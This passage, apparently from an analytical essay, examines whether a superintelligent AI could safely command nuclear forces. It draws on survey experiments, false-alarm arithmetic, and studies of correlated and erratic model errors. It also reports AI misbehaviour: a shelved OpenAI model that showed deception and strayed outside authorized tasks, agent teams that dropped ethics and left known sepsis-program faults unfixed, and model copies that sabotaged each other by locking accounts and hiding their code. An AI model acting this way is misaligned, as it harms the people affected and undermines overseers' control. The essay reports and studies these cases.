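A state might also automate to frighten others. A threat to attack a nuclear power with nuclear weapons is hard to believe because carrying it out would be ruinous. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a machine avoids this problem. A computer does not take the consequences of retaliation into account unless someone programs it to, so a leader who turns one on is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

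Three survey experiments in Britain tested the idea with a scenario set in 2030, after a Russian invasion of Estonia. All participants read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin to NATO, then an explicit threat to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO sent missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version of the threat, humans kept control of the launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically. Members of the public read only one version, while members of parliament read both in random order.

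The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the human-controlled one.

| Sample | Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO acts | Willingness to defy the threat | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
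| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

Participants in the first survey read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second survey left this sentence out because a real system might have an override. The effect on willingness to defy the threat was then no longer significant.

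The politicians' answers are odd because the machine made them less willing to defy Russia, even though they did not think it was more likely to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. In their 2026 article they write that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. The claim about credibility is well supported for the public but not for the politicians. A survey about an imaginary crisis is also weak evidence of what a cabinet would do in a real one.

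Putting a machine in command of nuclear weapons might help a state coerce an opponent, but only if the machine is too crude to weigh the consequences of launching. A superintelligence that could weigh them might decide not to launch, and the opponent would know this. To get the coercive benefit, the state would have to stop the AI from using its judgement, and so give up the main reason for having it.

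### Losing control without giving it away

A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine, now or later. It responds to research such as a King's College London study, in which language models in simulated crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. Such studies assume that a leader would consult an AI or hand over the decision, but political leaders are confident in their own judgement. An elected leader who proposed delegating the decision would face a public outcry. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. Armed forces also have little practical need to delegate launches. They want AI for finding moving targets in conventional war, whereas most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance.

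This argument is persuasive about a leader calmly giving up the decision in peacetime, but less persuasive about one who expects to be killed in the first strike. Leaders have given up this decision when they feared they would not live to make it. American presidents delegated launch authority to officers for decades, and Saddam Hussein did something similar.

A leader who still formally makes the decision can also lose much of the actual control over it. Kimball warns that commanders under pressure may get lists of options written by an algorithm. Shanahan worries about AI further from the nuclear decision, in intelligence and conventional systems, because the people deciding about nuclear weapons may not know that it has shaped the information they receive. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options.

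During the war with Iran in 2026, a false report by an analyst who had used AI may have nearly led the American military to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The operation did not involve nuclear forces, but the military believed the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the mistake. The story comes from CNN, which cited four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN did not establish exactly what the AI had contributed. Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source.

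Humans were in the loop at every stage of that operation. They eventually caught the error, which counts in favor of human control, but they had also let it through from one stage to the next until the planes took off.

Short warning times, already a problem in the Cold War, make this harder. AI Frontiers warns that maneuvering hypersonic weapons could leave leaders less than ten minutes to verify an attack and choose a response. With so little time, a president can accept or reject a recommendation but can hardly examine it. Horowitz notes that AI could also give people longer to think by recognizing a launch sooner. They would get that extra time only if the military's procedures reserved it for deliberation instead of using it to respond faster.

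A superintelligent adviser would make the problem worse. Petrov had reasons to doubt his computer. An officer who knew that the AI had already considered every such reason, and was right far more often than people, would find it hard to justify overruling it. The human veto would therefore weaken as the adviser improved, even if no one decided to abolish it.

### The organizations that build the AI

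A government that wanted a superintelligent command would probably depend on a private company for it. The Modern War Institute contrasts today's developers with the scientists of the Manhattan Project, who worked in isolation for the state. Sagan's evidence comes mostly from armed forces, so applying it to these companies is an inference. But the companies also do hazardous work while competing with rivals, and the people who want to release a model are often not the ones who have to vouch for its safety.

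In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that OpenAI was pausing some of its training for two weeks. The company then stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. During that pause, Reuters carried a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

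Compared with what the American commands did after October 1962, OpenAI's response looks like learning. Its managers heard about the problem, stopped work and changed the rules. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, the company says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

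There are reasons to be less impressed. The second pause began about a month after the first, and the stricter rules came only after the failure they were meant to prevent. Most of the details come from the company. Digital Market Reports wrote that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. In late November Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Competition may explain part of the unease. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development. They would have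 had less reason to ask if they had expected their employers to slow down on their own.

On balance, the events show an organization that learns from trouble after it happens, at least when the trouble is visible and the consequences of stopping are bearable. Military use would weaken both conditions. Secrecy would keep outsiders from hearing about a failed test or a resignation, and OpenAI could stop for eleven days because no enemy was waiting to take advantage of the pause.

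A nuclear command could take its AI out of service for eleven days only if people with recent practice and the authority to take over were ready to run the weapons. A state that kept such people would still have the kind of organizational problems Sagan described, including a military service with its own reasons to want the AI to fail. The state could save money and avoid these problems by letting those people go, but then it would have nobody to put in charge when the AI needed to be switched off.

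## Whether greater intelligence would end bounded rationality and accidents

If a state put a superintelligence in command of its nuclear forces, and the AI pursued exactly the aims the state gave it, its greater intelligence ought to help most with the failures that Sagan traced to bounded rationality.

### What a superintelligent command could fix

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They also list advantages that digital systems gain as computing power grows. Such a system can hold far more in working memory than a person, share what it learns with other copies, and restore a copy with all its memories intact.

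At Vandenberg in 1962, nobody considered the armed missiles and the scheduled test launch together. An AI with access to every unit's plans could check each activity against all the others and assess how the combination would look from Moscow. Among 1,000 activities there are about 500,000 pairs. Four failures combined at Three Mile Island, and 1,000 activities contain about 41 billion sets of four. A computer could check all of these, which no human staff could do.

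The AI could also drop outdated routines. The Egyptian air force lost most of its planes in 1967 because it never considered how its patrol timetable looked to Israel, and an AI could check every timetable for this problem daily. In 1973, American commands repeated many of the operations that had gone wrong in 1962. An AI could permanently remember every incident that someone reported. It would also weigh evidence equally well at any hour.

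AI already searches software for hidden failures in this way. Genewein and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, in which AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws that could each give a user unauthorized powers over the machine. But the Linux code is open to inspection and a quick test shows whether a suspected flaw is real, while a nuclear command cannot inspect its enemy's forces or test a war.

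Still, an AI this good would probably make the plain oversights in Sagan's evidence rare. He allowed that an omniscient organization could find every flaw in advance, and a superintelligence would come much closer to that than any military staff. But it would still be finite. The same 1,000 activities form about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets of twenty, too many to check one by one, so the AI would have to judge which ones deserve attention. Its rationality would therefore still be bounded, though its limits should cause far fewer accidents than a human staff's do.

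### Judging a warning without a record of wars

Greater intelligence cannot supply records of events that have not happened. *The Uncertainty of the Unthinkable* (2023) argues that nobody can say whether a war would stay limited after the first use of nuclear weapons on a battlefield, because there are no cases from which to infer causes. Narrower questions are easier to answer, such as whether the communications in a nuclear command system work as intended, an example given in the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). An AI could become extremely good at answering such questions and still know little about what an enemy would do after a first strike.

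The gap matters most when an alarm sounds. Suppose the AI decides once an hour whether an attack is under way, and the chance of an attack in any hour is one in a million. That is about 0.9 percent a year, a risk that the years of nuclear peace since 1949 cannot rule out. Suppose the AI also detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 hours without one. In a billion hours, there would be about 1,000 attacks, of which it would detect 990, and about 100,000 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm signaled a real attack would therefore be only about 1 percent.

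Even if the AI caught every attack, the chance that an alarm meant a real attack would still be about 1 percent, because false alarms would still far outnumber real ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 10 million instead would raise that chance to about 91 percent, because the billion hours would then contain about 100 false alarms and 990 real ones.

A superintelligence might well reach that rate by learning to recognize sunlight on clouds and every other known source of error, but it would be difficult to confirm that it had. An observer would need about 30 million hours without a false alarm, or more than 3,400 years, to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in 10 million hours. The AI could run simulations instead, but the result would depend on whether they included every important cause of false alarms. Soviet engineers, for example, would have needed to include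 the reflection that caused their satellites' false alarm in 1983. Horowitz also raises the risk that someone might hack an algorithm for detecting launches.

The other number in the calculation, the chance of attack before the alarm, is even harder to estimate. In a crisis the AI might put it at one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. An alarm from even the poorer system, with a false alarm every 10,000 hours, would then imply a 91 percent chance of attack. The whole difference would come from a judgement about the rival's intentions, not from better sensors. Two superintelligences with different estimates of those intentions could therefore reason perfectly from the same radar data and disagree about whether a war had begun.

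Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a mathematical ideal of intelligence that no real computer could run. Even AIXI has to start with assumptions about how likely different worlds are and revise them as evidence comes in. It does best on average across the worlds it considers, but not necessarily in each one. That guarantee is excellent for most purposes, but a nuclear command has to make the right decisions in the one world it is actually in.

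Some uncertainty comes from physics, because small measurement errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson, in *The Power of Intelligence*, give the example of weather forecasts, which after about ten days are worse than a guess based on past climate. If an error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days. They think some important human behavior is probably unpredictable for similar reasons.

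One reader of their essay objected that intelligence is more than prediction. People prepare for whatever weather comes, and a good pinball player keeps the ball where it can be controlled. The objection is fair, and it suggests that a wise command would keep forces that could survive an attack and respond to an uncertain alarm by waiting to see whether anything exploded. Schelling recommended much the same in 1960. But whether the AI could safely wait would depend on how well its weapons could survive, as well as on its intelligence.

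### A rival that adapts

A warning system can mistake clouds for missiles, and an enemy might also deceive it deliberately. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), the RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that computers cannot be relied on to remove uncertainty from war, however powerful they become.

He was arguing against an old military hope. Lin (2025), reviewing the book in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, recalls that in 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted it would become possible, early in the 21st century, to find and target anything that moved on the surface of the earth. Some analysts now expect AI to make it possible to find and target mobile missiles and submarines, which would leave states without a second-strike force.

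Geist's first objection is that the data may be false. A report of troop movements may be planted, and a sensor may be faulty. An analyst who uses such data needs a theory of which reports to ignore. The analyst cannot settle whether that theory is right by collecting more reports, because they may be false too.

He also draws on computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a problem requires. Many arrangements of enemy forces could produce the same sensor readings. Extra data rules some of them out but also gives the computer more to reconcile. In the hardest cases, the work grows faster than the computing power likely to be available, so the answer could come too late to help find a submarine.

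Lin adds that the proofs concern worst cases, that ordinary cases may be much easier, and that an approximate answer may be good enough and take far less computation. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) argues that some problems resist even good approximations, but this does not show that finding submarines is one of them. Proofs of difficulty also often rest on unproved assumptions, which AI has begun to challenge. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, among AI's recent results. The complexity argument is therefore a weak basis for confidence that submarines will stay hidden.

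The argument from deception is stronger because it depends only on the opponent reacting. Lin observes that a state knows its own forces better than its enemy does and can test tricks against its own simulated attacks. When radar exposed bombers, air forces flew lower and dropped chaff, strips of material that clutter a radar screen. AI also gives the hiding side new tools. Geist calls systems that use them "fog-of-war machines", and Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, lists faked signals, altered images and physical objects designed to fool an AI's image recognition. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) describes rapid development of generative AI for such purposes, including faking text and audio messages.

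A state hiding its weapons also has an easier task than an attacker trying to find them. Suppose it has ten mobile launchers and the attacker's AI can locate each with 95 percent probability, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is about 60 percent. If the attacker wants to be 99.9 percent sure of escaping retaliation, as in the earlier example of Waltz's reasoning, its AI has to locate each launcher with about 99.99 percent probability. The defender can also choose the launchers' routes at random, which leaves no pattern for even a superintelligence to learn.

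An equally capable rival is also hard to predict because each side's best move depends on what the other expects it to do, and neither has enough computing power to run a full copy of the other while doing its own thinking. The original theory of AIXI could not represent a second AIXI. Genewein and colleagues note that a recent extension allows for such rivals. However, an agent that can reason about an equal still does not necessarily know what it will do.

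All this assumes that both sides have time to adapt. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's view with that of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who fear that a rival's progress towards superintelligence could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike. Both views could be right at different times. A state that reached superintelligence first might find its rival's submarines before the rival learned to hide them better, and Geist's argument gives little reason for reassurance about that period.

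Even where his argument holds, it is only partly reassuring for Waltz. Deception protects the forces that would retaliate, which keeps *r*, the chance of retaliation, high, but it can also be used to fake an attack. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal 2019) opens with a scene from the film *WarGames* in which an AI fills American warning screens with Soviet missiles that do not exist. A third party that wanted two nuclear powers to fight might try the same. In the better of the two warning systems above, suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance each hour that someone fakes an attack well enough to fool the AI. The chance that an alarm signals a real attack then falls from 91 percent to about 9 percent. An AI that knew this would distrust its alarms, while one that did not would still be 91 percent sure of an attack that was probably not happening.

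### Evidence that arrives at its own speed

A superintelligence would think faster than an officer but would not get its evidence much sooner. In 1983 the ground radars could not have confirmed an attack until the warheads rose above the horizon, and an AI in Petrov's place would have had to wait just as long. Genewein and colleagues list the pace of the physical world among the limits that no level of intelligence removes.

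People need time to correct an AI command from outside. According to War on the Rocks, AI, hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons will together push military decisions to machine speed. Suppose two AI commands watch each other's forces, and each responds within a second to any sign of a higher alert. Even if people could halt one within 35 seconds, the time in which OpenAI says it can cut off a job's output, the two could already have exchanged 35 moves.

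An AI that understood every connection inside its own command would make that command less complex in the sense used in Perrow's theory of accidents, since fewer failures would combine in ways that baffled whoever was in charge. But its command and the rival's would also form a single system, and the AI could not see inside the rival's half. Fast responses would couple the two halves more tightly than slow human staffs did.

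An AI need not answer within a second, though. It could follow a rule to wait an hour before raising an alert, and an AI that understood the danger might suggest such a rule. The rule would be safe only if the rival could not destroy the state's forces within that hour. A state whose weapons were easy to destroy would choose a fast command system, because a slow one might not act before the weapons were lost.

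### Copies that fail together

To guard against errors by a single AI, a state could have one AI assess satellite data and another assess radar data, and act only if they agreed. Common-mode failures, in which one cause makes both systems fail, would limit the benefit, as they did for the two warning devices exposed to the same power cut. If each AI failed once in 1,000 trials and a tenth of those failures had a shared cause, both would fail together about once in 10,000 trials.

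Making each check more reliable does not remove the problem of shared failures. Suppose better AI cuts each check's failure rate from one in 1,000 trials to one in 10,000, but a tenth of failures are still shared. Joint failures then fall tenfold, from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. If all failures were independent, joint failures would fall a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 100 million.

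Copies of one model are likely to share far more than a tenth of their failures. They have learned the same things from the same data, so they have the same gaps, and an image that fools one copy will probably fool them all if an enemy finds it. Researchers call widespread reliance on the same model algorithmic monoculture, an idea that Kleinberg and Raghavan formalized in 2021, according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026).

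Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the effect in copies of a small language model from Meta. Ten copies bet in a simulated market on which of two answers to a question was true. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than a single copy working alone. The correlation between any two copies' errors, written *ρ*, was about 0.70. For *N* forecasters, the number of independent forecasters they are worth is

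*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

which gives about 1.4 for ten copies. As *N* grows, the result approaches 1/*ρ*, so a thousand copies would also be worth about 1.4. Forty copies did no better than five in the experiment. Mixing two companies' models helped somewhat, raising the figure to a little over two.

Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference optimization, a stage of training that steers a model towards answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. They tested only questions with two possible answers, from a collection built around popular misconceptions, which may have exaggerated the correlation.

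Buying from several companies is therefore a sensible precaution, but models from different companies still tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent for random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Models also judged each other poorly, because a judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though some of the questions may have leaked into their training data.

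*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such figures depend on what the researcher counts as independence. Two models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard, and a differently trained model would not help with a question that is too hard for all of them. The reason matters less for the danger, since two checks that both miss an attack have failed together whatever the cause. A different kind of backup is more promising, such as a rule that no launch may happen until a nuclear weapon has exploded, because although that rule could also fail, the failure would not come from a model's training data.

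### Random errors and consistent ones

An AI may also be wrong in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of failure to expect as models improve: consistent pursuit of the wrong outcome, or behavior too erratic to serve any goal. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the right answer and the model's average answer, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence here means the share of the total error that comes from variance, on a scale from 0 to 1.

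Suppose two AIs each assess the same false alarm 100 times, with "attack" scored as 1 and "no attack" as 0. The first answers "attack" every time. Its error is 1, all of it bias, so its incoherence (the share of error due to variance) is 0. The second answers "attack" in 30 runs, for an average of 0.3. Its squared bias is 0.09 and its variance is 0.21, so its incoherence is 0.21/0.30, or 0.7. A majority vote over many runs would correct only the second AI.

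Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, usually at least 30 times on each task. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety-related behavior. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

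The clearest result was that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This could be because harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. In the step-by-step task, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, as if the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

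These findings seem to conflict with those of Begin and colleagues, whose copies mostly failed together. The difference may be due to the tasks, since Begin's models gave quick answers to short questions, while Hägele's reasoned at length, and scatter grew with longer reasoning. A nuclear command would need both quick answers and long reasoning, so it could suffer from both shared and scattered errors.

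The study provides much less evidence about superintelligence. Its models date from 2025 and were far below that level, and even among them, size had no consistent effect on incoherence. Incoherence also measures only the share of error that comes from variance, not how large the error is. If a weak model's error is 0.1 and 40 percent of it is variance, its variance is 0.04. If a far stronger model's error is 0.001 and 90 percent of it is variance, its variance is 0.0009. The stronger model is more incoherent by this measure but much safer to rely on. The study does show that greater capability does not by itself guarantee consistency, which counts against assuming that a superintelligence would fail only by carrying out a coherent plan.

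Erratic errors are easier to catch than systematic ones before the AI has made a decision. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging the answers from several runs of o4-mini reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of runs but left bias unchanged. A command could likewise assess a warning 32 times and average the results, but it could not do this with a launch, or even with an alert that the rival had already seen.

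Averaging would also not correct errors caused by giving the AI the wrong objective. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks whose objectives they considered well specified, but they worry that where an objective is badly specified, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink. Unlike a multiple-choice question, the question of how great a risk of false alarm a state should accept to be sure of retaliating has no answer key.

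## Whether a superintelligent command would act as one agent or many

Greater intelligence alone would not have won over the admirals who resisted Polaris, because they were defending their service's parochial interests. A superintelligent command could avoid such quarrels if it were a single agent. But it would have to watch satellites, plan operations and direct submarines at once. AI systems that do large jobs today usually run as many copies, each with its own task and record of what it has done.

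Sagan's theory contains two explanations of parochial interests. The first is that officers want promotion and are loyal to the service that trained them. The second, from Perrow, is that dividing up work causes conflict whoever does it. If careers and loyalties cause most of the trouble, a state could remove most of it by replacing its officers with copies of one AI. But if Perrow is right, the copies would also come into conflict once they had different jobs.

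### What copies have in common

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson described a future in which computers run emulations of human brains. He expected copies of the same person to form clans whose members would naturally trust one another. Wei Dai made a related argument about AI in a 2019 post, *AGI Will Drastically Increase Economies of Scale*. Human organizations become less efficient as they grow, because the work of coordinating people increases faster than their number. Copies of an AI that all serve the same person would avoid most of that work, so an organization of copies could grow much larger than any company can today.

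In a nuclear command, no copy would have a career or a budget to protect, so a copy at a missile base would gain little by hiding a mistake. The other copies could read its records anyway, which the investigators at Malmstrom could not do with the officers there. Copies can also predict each other. A copy at headquarters can work out what a copy on a submarine will conclude from a message by considering what it would conclude itself.

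Copies can share a value and still want different outcomes, as two brothers do when both want to be king. This happens if each copy wants to complete the task its operators gave it. Copying prevents conflict only if the shared value is about the world, such as keeping the country safe, and not about the copy's own success.

Thinking alike doesn't guarantee cooperation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does it. Although the agents could talk to each other, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same moment. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started work on a shared project at the same time gave their part of it exactly the same name. Agents that make the same choices can meet more easily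 but have more trouble dividing up work.

### Why the command would have to be in pieces

A submarine that can fire only on orders from the capital may be useless once the capital is destroyed. A second-strike force therefore needs someone on board who can act alone. Under a fully automated command, that would be an AI that may have been out of contact for days.

Suppose the copy on the submarine and the copy at headquarters both start the day putting the chance of an attack at one in 1,000. Then the submarine's radio goes quiet. An attack would silence it nine times in ten, while ordinary faults silence it on one peaceful day in a hundred. The submarine copy should now put the chance of an attack at about 8 percent. The headquarters copy can see that a transmitter has failed, so it puts the chance close to zero. Both copies have the same values and have reasoned correctly. Headquarters can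 even predict what the submarine copy will think, but can't tell that copy about the transmitter until the transmitter works again.

The copies might not stay identical for long. Running a submarine takes different skills from reading satellite images, and further training in those skills could change an AI's goals as well as its knowledge. A state could buy AI from several companies to reduce shared errors and get more independent checks, but it would lose some unity of purpose because the developers would have trained their agents to different standards.

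### Jobs that belong to nobody

Teams of AI agents with separate roles in a shared task already have one failing in common with the organizations Sagan studied. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. Ten tasks asked for consulting proposals and were based on conduct that American regulators had acted against, such as a lender's discriminatory loans. The other two asked for software, one program to recommend news articles and one to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In all 12 tasks, the agents could do better on the business goal by behaving less ethically.

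Teams of Anthropic's Opus 4.1 agents achieved better business results than single agents but followed Anthropic's published principles for its models less closely. On the consulting tasks, where an AI judge scored ethics from 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. With refusals excluded, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical.

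The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while agents with narrow ones, such as financial projections or web searches, did their assigned work. When some agents objected to a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and finished it without them. In one run of the news task, an agent asked another to approve a strategy that maximized misinformation. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but it approved the request without mentioning the difference.

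Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In their basic team, a manager agent split each software task among eight coders, who could not message one another. The sepsis program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 already brings the average to $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, much as a nuclear command has to choose between being ready to retaliate and being safe from accidents.

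Srinivasan and colleagues measured safety on this task by the share of sepsis cases the program caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models they tested, a team of agents scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Either task alone would have been misleading about how capability affects the gap.

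The researchers' main explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which group members fail to act on a problem that each would have dealt with alone. Coders in a team were less likely to run the finished program on real data and so to discover that it missed patients. Those who did discover the fault often left it alone because it was outside their assignment. To test the explanation, the researchers had another model read every transcript and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it. They then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the basic team disappeared when they controlled for these three behaviors.

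| Arrangement (sepsis task, all models) | Safety score compared with the basic team | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points higher | 84% |
| Team with one coder as safety lead | 26.4 points higher | 76% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 points higher | 6% |
| Team with both | 31.8 points higher | 62% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points higher (not significant) | 74% |

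The safety lead could change any coder's files. The document the manager wrote before dividing the work seems instead to have helped by making each coder more cautious. Using both was the most reliable remedy on the two software tasks. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. On the sepsis task, neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety.

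That last result may be partly because the agents are copies. Suppose each of nine people has a 10 percent chance of dealing with a problem that is nobody's job. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 61 percent. Nine copies that reason identically will either all act or all leave it to somebody else, so the chance stays at 10 percent. Real agents in a team have different tasks, so they won't match this perfectly, but the more alike they are, the less a command can count on one of them to speak up.

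The evidence has gaps. On the news task, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the difference for only one model, Opus 4.7. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in two OpenAI models. In Shen's study, moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap on the consulting and sepsis tasks but left it unchanged on the news task. The large sepsis gaps in Srinivasan's later study came from still newer models. The two studies organized their teams differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the results give little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

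Giving every agent more initiative would also be an unwise remedy. An agent that stays within its assignment is often doing what its operators want, and the officers at Malmstrom caused trouble by going beyond their assignments. The experiments support making one agent responsible for the whole. At Vandenberg in 1962, such an agent could have stopped the test launch. In a superintelligent command, it would need authority over everything from the sensors to the missiles, so the command's safety would depend heavily on it.

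### What large teams can finish

AI teams can also be very good at long projects. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that worked without active human intervention to write a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler could build the Linux kernel.

Mathematics provides a larger example. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Two months later, Martin (2026) reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. One agent led and 999 helped, with no researcher steering them. They started from a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the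 earlier work, and used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work.

A thousand agents can therefore pursue one purpose for more than a day. Early attempts at the first proof failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. A better way of tracking the unfinished pieces solved that problem. This fix supports the case for unity, since a superintelligence should have no trouble keeping good records.

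But a proof is unusually well suited to a team because a computer checks every step. An agent's careless error gets caught, and a correct piece stays correct whatever the other agents do. The sepsis program was different because each part could do exactly what its coder intended while the program as a whole let patients die. Some work in a nuclear command is more like the proof, such as checking software or finding clashes between schedules. Judging an alarm is more like the sepsis task, since the agents have to weigh the risk of missing an attack against the risk of acting on a false alarm.

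To act as one, the agents must also combine what each of them knows. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options. The facts known to all four favored the worse option, while facts known to only one agent showed that the other was better. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 percent of runs, and groups of the other models in only 17 to 36 percent. That is a large improvement, but a warning team that fails 15 percent of the time would sometimes overlook the one agent that had recognized a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds.

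More trust among the agents would help here but could be dangerous elsewhere. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing well about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent. A submarine's AI would need to accept accurate reports and reject false ones, because a message that contradicts its sensors might be a correction from headquarters or a forgery.

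### Copies with incompatible orders

Teams can neglect a problem without being factions that want different things. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with shared goals fail to cooperate, from conflict, in which their goals differ, and from collusion, which is unwelcome cooperation. The sepsis teams miscoordinated, since nobody had given the coders opposing aims. The admirals who resisted Polaris were in conflict, so we need evidence other than the sepsis teams to tell whether an AI command would have factions like theirs.

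In one of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model were ordered to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and at first none of them knew about the others. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and turned to sabotage. They locked each other's accounts, shut down each other's work and disguised their own. The copies had no careers or service loyalties, and they came into conflict because of their orders. This is good evidence for Perrow's view that dividing the work can be enough to cause conflict.

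Anthropic ran 120 of these fights for each model. With Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, in which all the copies agreed to stop. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never reached a settlement. In many of the truces, the copies apologized, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to step in. A superintelligence should be at least as quick to realize that another copy is following orders too. But Mythos-class models, though very capable, often locked the other copies out before making peace. A short lockout does little harm to a software project, but in a nuclear command it might happen during an alert.

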